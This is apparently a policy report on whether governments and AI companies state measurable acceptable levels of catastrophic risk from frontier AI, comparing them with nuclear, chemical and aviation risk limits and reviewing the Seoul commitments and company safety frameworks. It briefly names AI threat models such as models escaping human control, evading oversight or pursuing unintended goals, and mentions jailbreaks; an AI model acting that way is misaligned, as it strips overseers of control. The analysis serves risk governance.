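# How national AI strategies state, or avoid stating, acceptable levels of catastrophic risk

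## What it means to state an acceptable level of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year probably won't next year. Many researchers and some governments worry that such models could cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on that scale, from mass deaths to human extinction. Each law or strategy sets its own minimum for how much harm counts as catastrophic, if it sets one at all.

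Several governments publish the chance of disaster they will permit from nuclear plants and aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reviewed the main AI rules of the European Union, the United States and China and concluded that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. The review covered AI of every kind, including systems for loan decisions and automatic braking. Finding out how large a chance of catastrophe any government says it will accept from frontier AI requires a closer reading of what each has written. Some terms need defining first, because "risk", "acceptable" and "threshold" are each used in several senses.

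### Risk has two parts

People call something "risky" because it will probably go wrong or because the results would be terrible if it did. Safety regulators consider both probability and severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), from Britain's regulator of industrial dangers, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk more strictly as the probability of a specified bad event within a specified period or as the result of a specified situation. HSE insists that risk cannot be reduced to a single quantity.

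Few people would treat a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths the same as a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths, although multiplying probability by number of deaths gives an average of one death a year for both. HSE observes that people take one accident with many victims more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident also brings disruption, fear and questions about who was responsible.

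HSE also distinguishes risk from hazard, which is something's inherent potential to cause harm. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. The risk depends on who can access the model, how many of them want to kill people, and what obstacles they face.

### Tolerance and four kinds of threshold

Five kinds of statement can be read as a limit on AI risk. The invented examples below, one of each kind, all concern the same hazard, a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

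| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The most risk an actor says it will accept, given as the probability of a harm of stated size over a stated period | "We accept a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 a year that help from AI leads to an epidemic with 10,000 or more deaths." |
| Risk threshold | A level of estimated risk at which a set action must follow | "If assessors put that chance above 1 in 200,000, developers must halt new releases." |
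| Capability threshold | A level of ability in a model at which a set action must follow | "If a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known virus, its developer must withhold it until safeguards are in place." |
| Compute threshold | An amount of training computation above which legal duties apply | "Developers must test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for biological misuse." |
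| Harm threshold | A number of deaths or amount of damage above which an event counts as catastrophic, with no probability attached | "An epidemic that AI helped to start is a catastrophe if it kills more than 100 people." |

Other writers define these terms differently. No universally accepted definitions exist, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting between AI companies, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in a paper with the same title, treat "risk tolerance" as another name for a risk threshold. They also point out that OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used "risk thresholds" for what were really levels of capability.

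Distinguishing tolerance from threshold is useful because a government can supply either without the other. It can announce a figure without attaching any duty to it, or call for action at a level it never defines. For example, NIST advises developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks are present", but declines to prescribe a risk tolerance in the same guidance.

Computation is used as a stand-in for a model's abilities, and abilities as a stand-in for risk. Developers can count computation before they start training, but it predicts ability only roughly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives two examples in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*: a small model with dangerous abilities can fall below a compute threshold, and a large, harmless one can exceed it. Testers can measure ability, but it also predicts harm only roughly.

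Two models can cross the same capability threshold and pose very different risks. Suppose both give identical help with a pathogen, but one company keeps its model behind filters and identity checks, while the other lets anyone download its model and remove the safeguards. The second model poses a much greater risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) criticizes capability thresholds on these grounds, arguing that they mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the outside circumstances that make it more or less likely.

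A harm threshold leaves out probability. A legislature that defines a catastrophe as an event causing more than 100 deaths has settled which events its law covers. The definition would be the same whether the legislature considered a 1-in-10 yearly chance of such an event acceptable or only a one-in-a-billion chance.

A government that states no risk tolerance still has an implied one, which outsiders can infer from what it permits or forbids. If it allows the release of a model that its own advisers think carries a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster, it is accepting a yearly risk of at least 1 in 1,000, whether or not any minister would defend that figure in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about companies. A developer with no explicit tolerance sets one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders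 then have trouble scrutinising that tolerance or noticing when it loosens. All twelve developers assessed in the paper scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, and many used words like "severe" without giving a measurable definition.

### Acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes acceptable risks from tolerable ones, although the two words mean much the same in ordinary English. In HSE's usage, people accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it and will keep trying to reduce it.

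HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three bands. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever the benefits. "Broadly acceptable" risks are so small that it would be unreasonable to demand more spending on them. Tolerable risks lie in between, and whoever runs the activity must make them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), stopping only when the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

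A single number can mark either of two boundaries. A government that announced "1 in 100,000 a year" might mean that it would forbid any higher risk, or that it would stop worrying about risks below that level. Koessler and colleagues, like most writers on AI, use "acceptable" for the upper boundary, the most risk that an actor will tolerate.

### Whose risk, and from how many models

A risk figure means nothing if it is averaged over people who don't face the risk. In an example from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the chance of dying in a hang-gliding accident was 1 in 20 million averaged over the whole population, but 1 in 670 a year for people who went hang-gliding.

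Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person exposed to it. Societal risk is the yearly chance that it kills many people at once. Two hazards can pose the same individual risk but very different societal risks. In a country of 70 million people, for example, a hazard that gives every resident a one-in-a-million chance of death each year could cause about 70 separate deaths annually. It could also cause no deaths in almost every year, with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone together. The second case is worse, but a limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish it from the first, so such a limit is not enough on its own for AI catastrophes.

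A limit can also cover one source of risk or many. HSE recognised that every reactor could meet its own limit while the reactors together carried a much larger risk. In 1988 it proposed a limit for an entire programme of reactors. By 1992 it had settled for a limit on each plant, because it could not know the risks of future designs, and because decisions on new stations would be made one at a time.

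Suppose a government allows each AI model a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten developers run five models each, and the risks simply add up, each developer accounts for a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000 and society faces about 1 in 2,000, even though every model is within the limit. A government that wants to limit the total risk has to cap it directly or limit the number of models as well.

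Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, provided that the baseline is clearly fixed. But the baseline moves if each developer compares its new model with a rival's latest. Each increase in risk can then look negligible while the total climbs, a pattern that Ziosi and colleagues compare to boiling a frog.

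### A five-part test

These distinctions boil down to five things that a reader can look for in any government text:

1. **The harm.** What kind of event does the limit cover?
2. **Its size.** How many deaths, or how much damage?
3. **Its probability.** How likely may the event be?
4. **The period and the population.** Over what length of time, and among which people?
5. **The response.** Who must do what when the risk exceeds the limit?

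The first four come almost directly from HSE's definition of risk and its warning about hang-gliders. Koessler and colleagues show how easily readers can misread a figure without them. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones together, although the number is more than three times as large. The period matters too, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year grows to nearly 1 in 10 over a century. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that the population covered by an AI limit may have to be the whole world, because companies sell their models globally and the harm could occur anywhere.

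The fifth part makes the figure a rule. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the permitted probability of failure before engineers test systems against it. Without the published figure, the engineers would have no standard for deciding whether a system passes.

The test should accept a range such as "10,000 to 100,000 deaths" or "1 to 5%", since demanding more would be asking for false precision. "Severe" and "unlikely" are too vague, because two honest officials could take them to mean values that differ by a factor of a thousand. A promise that something "must never happen" states a principle but leaves the third part blank. It appears to set the probability at zero, but HSE starts from the premise that there is no such thing as nil risk, and a government that promises zero has not said what remaining chance it would tolerate.

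Here is an invented statement that supplies all five parts:

> In any calendar year, no single AI model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a deliberately caused epidemic that kills 10,000 or more people worldwide, compared with a world without that model. If the safety regulator estimates that a model exceeds this limit, the developer must withdraw it within 24 hours and keep it withdrawn until the regulator agrees that the risk is back under the limit.

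The harm is a deliberate epidemic, the size is 10,000 deaths, the probability is an extra 1 in 100,000, the period is a year and the population is everyone. The regulator estimates the probability, and the developer withdraws the model if the estimate exceeds the limit. This statement is complete, though not necessarily wise. Its completeness lets a critic make specific objections, such as that the limit is far too high, that nobody can estimate the probability, or that a limit for each model does not limit the total risk.

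The statement "AI must be safe" meets none of the five criteria. A government could quote it to support banning frontier models or releasing every one of them. It sets no limit, so even after a disaster, nobody could work out whether the risk beforehand had been acceptable.

### Which texts count as a strategy

In this report, a national AI strategy is any text in which a government formally sets out its position on AI, whether a plan, a law, an executive order, an official framework, or a formal statement by a head of government. Voluntary frameworks like NIST's count because a government can state a risk tolerance without enforcing it.

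Formal statements by leaders also count as strategy. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and called for international agreement on four guardrails. The government published his position as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It gives no size of harm, probability or period, but the test applies to it because it is an official commitment. Two days later the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about human extinction from AI (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). His remark is evidence of what officials fear, but it does not count as strategy because it sets no policy. Companies' own safety policies do not count either, except where a law gives them force.

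## How governments came to publish numbers for other hazards

Regulators of chemical works, nuclear plants and aircraft have published limits on catastrophic risk for decades. Most of these limits meet the first four parts of the five-part test but are weaker on the fifth, the required response. The main ones come from Britain's HSE, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Dutch government, and the American and European aviation regulators.

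| Regulator | Limit | What one limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 1988 and 1992 | 1 in 1,000 a year that a worker dies | One worker in any industry |
| HSE, 1988 and 1992 | 1 in 10,000 a year that a member of the public dies | One person's risk from one large plant |
| HSE, 2001 | 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 or more | One major industrial activity, such as a company's chemical site, a pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods |
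| NRC, 1986 | About 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death in a reactor accident | An average person within a mile of one plant |
| NRC, 1986 | About 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer | An average person within ten miles of one plant |
| Dutch government, 1989 | 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident killing 10 or more, falling steeply for larger accidents | One hazardous site |
| Aviation regulators | 1 in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure | One kind of failure in one aircraft |

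### The Sizewell B inquiry

Until the 1980s, British officials mostly left industrial risk to experts. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recalled that many of those experts thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public, while others thought most people would rather believe there was no risk at all.

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, disagreed. In his 1986 report he asked HSE to "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk". He argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE noted that he had also found that the nuclear inspectors' safety principles differed from the design rules of the state electricity company that wanted to build the plant.

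HSE published its answer in February 1988 and invited comments. According to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, 24 organisations and individuals replied. Michael Barnes then examined the document in public at a second inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, and HSE revised it in 1992.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took its figures for individual risk from dangers that people already faced. It set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, about the most that any large group of British workers, such as coalface miners or roofers, ordinarily accepted. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, because people living near a plant haven't chosen the danger. This happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE saw no reason to demand improvements that cost money when the risk was below 1 in a million, roughly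 the chance of being electrocuted at home.

Barnes wanted a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public around Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all large plants but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. The benchmark reflected both what the public would tolerate and what new stations could achieve.

The limit on large accidents has a more political origin. Canvey Island, on the Thames, had a cluster of hazardous installations close to housing. A detailed HSE study of them led to safety improvements. Parliament debated the results, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE generalised that judgement about one place into its 2001 limit.

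Government bodies also interpreted the Canvey precedent differently. In 1991 a government advisory committee read it as showing that a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of 500 deaths was just tolerable. Ten years later HSE cited it in support of the same frequency for 50 deaths, which is ten times stricter.

### How ALARP works

A British operator who meets the limit still has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose that a chemical site has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, and that a new shut-off system would halve that chance. HSE's approach then runs as follows:

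1. **Check the limit.** The risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year, so the site may operate. If it were above, the operator would have to reduce it whatever the cost, or close.
2. **Estimate the benefit.** Halving the chance prevents an average of 0.0025 deaths a year (50 deaths times 1 in 20,000), or 0.05 deaths over the 20 years that the system will last.
3. **Put a price on it.** HSE's 2001 benchmark for preventing one death was about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £50,000.
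4. **Compare the cost.** The operator must buy the system unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £60,000 the operator clearly has to pay. At £5 million the operator can almost certainly refuse.

Between those two prices, the answer is a matter of judgement. HSE expects operators to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk gets closer to the limit. The courts have never said what ratio counts as gross disproportion, so even the best-known numerical system for tolerating risk leaves a central quantity undefined. HSE says that neither the regulator nor industry has asked the courts to define it, because both see drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers.

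### How an F-N line works

For every number of deaths N, an F-N line gives the highest accepted yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

Take an invented site with three possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000. Another would kill 60 (1 in 10,000), and the worst would kill 200 (1 in 50,000). An analyst checks the site in three steps:

1. For each N, add up the chances of all accidents that would kill at least N people. All three accidents kill 10 or more, so F at 10 deaths is about 1 in 1,600. Only two kill 50 or more, which gives about 1 in 8,300. At 200 deaths only the worst one counts, at 1 in 50,000.
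2. Plot these totals against N. This is the site's F-N curve.
3. Draw the limit on the same chart. The site fails if its curve rises above the limit at any point.

According to TU Delft's online engineering textbook *Safety Standards*, the quantities that define a limit line include its height at one death and its slope. On the usual chart, where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase, a slope of −1 means that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer.

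HSE's 2001 document gives a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The table below extends that point using the 1991 advisory committee's slope of −1. The Dutch line passes through 1 in 1,000 a year at one death and has a slope of −2, but the government applied it only to 10 or more deaths. According to a review by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009), practice elsewhere in Europe has moved towards the Dutch line's height and slope.

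| Deaths (N or more) | British limit, per year | Dutch limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The invented site passes the British test at every accident size but fails the Dutch one at every size, by a factor of about 60 at 10 deaths and 800 at 200 deaths. The gap grows because the two slopes reflect different value judgments. Under the British line, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts the same as 1,000 accidents with one death each, while under the Dutch line it counts as much worse.

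The difference in practice was smaller than these figures suggest. The Dutch government treated its group-risk line as a guide value, which local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons, while its limit on individual risk (1 in a million a year) was binding. RIVM's *Reference Manual Bevb Risk Assessment* (2022) describes the standards for pipelines, which the government set by decree. These applied the group-risk line to each kilometre of route instead of each site, so pipelines and sites need separate comparisons with any British figure.

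### Three Mile Island and the American goals

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear power since 1954 without defining the term. For about twenty years regulators relied on cautious design rules and never directly addressed how safe was safe enough, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. They could not have answered with a number, because the first method for calculating the overall risk of an American reactor appeared only in 1975.

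In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By May the expert advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was recommending numerical safety goals. The presidential commission on the accident and the NRC's own special inquiry both told the agency to explain its safety philosophy better, and the NRC made a safety goal policy one of its formal post-accident tasks. The committee proposed trial figures in 1980. The NRC then held two public workshops, issued a draft policy and ran a two-year trial before adopting its final policy in August 1986.

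Under the policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of its neighbours, a principle it quantifies with two goals. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. NRC guidance converts these percentages into yearly risks of about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The first figure implies that an average American had about a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of dying in another kind of accident.

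Neither goal limits the total number of deaths. The cancer goal refers to "the population", but the NRC's advisers pointed out in 1985 that it limits individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people are affected. In 1980 the advisers had proposed a societal limit that gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, but the NRC left it out.

The NRC also tried to restrict large accidents by suggesting in its policy that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Staff then spent years trying to define a large release. They concluded that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and the commission let them stop in 1993.

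### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators derived their limit from crash records, as the European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309) explains. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, which allows one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, a figure they admitted was arbitrary. Dividing the allowance equally among these failures gives each a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

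The figure applies to one kind of failure at a time and excludes most pilot error, bad weather and sabotage, so it isn't the accepted chance of a crash. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year and each of the 100 kinds of failure occurred at exactly the permitted rate, the fleet would have about five catastrophic accidents a year.

### Whether the limits changed decisions

The British limits on individual risk have rarely forced anyone to stop, and HSE wrote in 2001 that they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000 a British construction worker's yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the permitted maximum. Even so, Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, report that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 document to set the boundaries in its own risk assessments.

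The limit on large accidents has had even less force. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal. HSE instead asks operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily and to leave bigger ones until equipment needs replacing. Yet HSE's estimates in the 2000s showed about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeding a criterion of one accident in 5,000 years that could harm 50 or more people. In 2007 HSE was still consulting on how to take account of societal risk when assessing safety measures at such sites.

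HSE's numbers mattered more in decisions about new housing and shops near chemical plants. In the 15 years to 1992, it assessed more than 5,000 proposals, using numerical bands of individual risk to decide what to advise. HSE gave cost as a reason for treating new and existing developments differently, since refusing permission for an unbuilt estate costs far less than rebuilding a factory next to an existing estate.

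In the United States, the NRC compared some of its past decisions with the goals during the two-year trial and found them generally consistent. By 1990, a sample of plants was already doing better than the health goals required. The commission refused to make the goals a condition of licensing because the risk estimates were too uncertain. NRC staff say the policy influences other decisions, mainly whether to order improvements at existing plants, but is not itself a regulation. An improvement that goes beyond adequate protection must increase safety substantially and justify its cost. Staff judge whether an increase is substantial using figures derived from the goals, such as a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, so the goals can block a new safety rule as well as support one.

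The aviation figure probably has the strongest effect, because a manufacturer must show that it meets the figure before it can sell an aircraft. But the figure applies only to failures that someone has classed as catastrophic. Boeing classed malfunctions of MCAS, flight-control software on its 737 MAX, as less severe, so the strictest standard did not apply. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

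Across all these industries, published numbers have had the most influence on things not yet built, and it is much harder to find a case where a published limit shut down something already running.

### When the worst outcome was the end of everyone

None of these limits was written with human extinction in mind. Scientists have had to consider that risk at least twice, and neither case led to an official limit.

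In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, soon found reasons to dismiss the idea. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument against it in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They calculated that the air would always lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They still recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

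In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Taken at face value, her account describes a threshold for extinction risk and a commitment to stop if the risk exceeded it. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

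There are good reasons to doubt that this threshold existed. The 1946 report contains no such probability. Compton's 1956 memoir describes a stricter standard, a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe argued in 1976 that ignition was impossible and that the question did not involve probability. Most likely, Compton or Buck turned a physicist's "no" into a small probability. Either way, the public learned of the supposed threshold 14 years after the test.

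The second case concerned a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which began operating in 2000. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything around it into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists argued that this would not happen. Part of their evidence was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. They used this to calculate an upper bound on the risk.

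Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised their use of those bounds in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). One group's main bound was a chance of 2 in 100 million, which allows an average of 120 deaths when multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. No regulator would knowingly approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, even without counting future generations.

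Kent objected that physicists had called a bound reassuring without first asking what bound would be good enough. He wasn't claiming that the collider was dangerous, and one group of physicists also had theoretical arguments against strangelets that its members thought conclusive on their own. He wanted society to agree on acceptable levels of risk before such experiments, with advice from experts who had no stake in them.

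### What made the numbers workable

Nuclear, chemical and aviation regulators had three advantages that the physicists lacked. One was a record of failures. HSE gives the example of a reactor whose main water pumps fail about once in 100 years, based on records of similar pumps. The shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both together is 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers can test each part separately, so they can check this estimate without waiting for both to fail together.

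The method is weaker where records are thin or where failures are linked, as when a power cut disables two pumps at once. HSE thought that human error and other factors left out of the calculation could raise the chance of a large release up to tenfold. It would not accept a claim that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, because testers can't try every combination of inputs. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 trial goals because it found no basis for measuring the risk. Frontier AI raises all of these difficulties.

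Regulators could also put an upper limit on the damage from the worst accident. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because the first burst of heat would scatter the fuel and stop the reaction. It can still do enormous damage, as Chernobyl did in 1986, but the amount of radioactive material in the core limits how much. A chemical site can release only what it stores, and an air crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. An analyst can therefore list the possible accidents and know roughly how bad the worst could be. A nuclear reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere would have had no such limit and could have killed everyone.

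Finally, an outside regulator could refuse permission. A British nuclear operator needed a site licence before starting construction and the inspectors' consent to restart a reactor after each periodic shutdown. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) required operators to meet its basic standards for the most serious risks even if doing so put them out of business. It made licensing decisions independently of government departments and the nuclear industry, unless a minister formally directed otherwise. By contrast, the atomic bomb project checked its own calculations in secret, and Brookhaven's director commissioned the laboratory's safety review. No outside regulator could have enforced a limit if either had announced one.

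## The Seoul commitments on intolerable risk, and what the signatories did

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for how much risk from frontier AI is too much, and governments promised to help identify such thresholds. Britain and South Korea ran the summit as a follow-up to the one held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023.

### Two promises

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the companies' text, lists the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China).

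Each company agreed to publish a safety framework (a policy for finding and controlling severe risks) before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and publish their reasons if they later changed their approach.

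The text let companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people would use the model, as long as someone could check whether a model had crossed it. A company could have stated a probability, but none had to.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Zhipu, a Chinese company, had already signed the corresponding pledge for companies.

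The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They had "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the French summit. The UK government said countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is stronger than what the ministers signed, because they aimed only at proposals and never called the thresholds shared.

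The two texts also call for different thresholds. The companies were to say when a severe risk becomes intolerable, while the ministers were to say only when a risk becomes severe, so a government could identify a severe risk and still permit it.

| Part of the test | Company commitments | Ministerial statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Severe risks", which each company specifies | Two examples: help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight |
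| Size | None | None |
| Probability | None | None |
| Period and population | None | None |
| Response | Don't develop or deploy the model | None |

The company text includes a drastic response but leaves each company to set the limit that would trigger it. The governments had not agreed on thresholds by the end of the French summit.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese developer Minimax. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that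 runs on devices. Two important Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for missing the deadline. The European Union and California have since attached legal duties to such frameworks, so the frameworks' wording now matters to regulators as well as the companies.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

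Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and averaged the results across four equally weighted areas. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

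The researchers also combined the highest score any company earned on each criterion. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
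| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Analysis and evaluation, the area that includes setting a risk tolerance, has the lowest combined score. Companies could fix much of their governance by copying each other, but they have much less to copy on acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

Low scores were to be expected, since the criteria describe what industries with decades of practice do. The scores also measure only what companies wrote. A company may take precautions it never publishes, or it may ignore its own policy, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the model card it had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. But the central finding about tolerance doesn't depend on fine scoring judgements, because anyone can check that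 the documents contain no probability.

### What the companies wrote about tolerance

Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI used a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it gave no figure for loss of control.

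OpenAI's and xAI's figures are harm thresholds, and they differ by a factor of at least ten in deaths and a hundred in dollars. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept, or over what period.

Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach any criterion of acceptable risk to its thresholds for misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, because it considered those thresholds exploratory. None of the twelve companies described a process for choosing a tolerable level of risk or committed to asking the public.

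### Why capability thresholds replaced probabilities

Companies instead set thresholds based on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy METR studied in August 2024 used these capability thresholds. They covered abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, explained the choice of capability thresholds over limits on risk in February 2025. It accepted that a limit on risk has the most direct link to harm, but argued that frontier AI lacks aviation's accident records, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and does damage through interactions with society that are hard to model. Setting a limit on risk would also require a difficult debate about values, which the Forum thought should involve many parties. Testers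 can measure a model's capabilities more easily than its risk, so the Forum called capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between limits on risk and limits on computation.

A framework built on capability thresholds works roughly like this:

1. The company names an ability that would make some catastrophe much easier to cause.
2. It tests each new model for that ability.
3. If the model has the ability, or may have it, the company adds safeguards.
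4. The company judges that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model.

The problem arises at step 4. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a pathogen, and that one in every 1,000 who get help starts an epidemic. A filter that stops 99% of the attempts leaves about a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an epidemic, and one that stops 99.9% leaves about 1 in 1,000. A company could describe either filter as robust. To decide whether either is good enough, it needs to know what chance of an epidemic is acceptable, which it can't get from a capability threshold.

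Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown in advance why its combination of thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts used to get round a model's restrictions.

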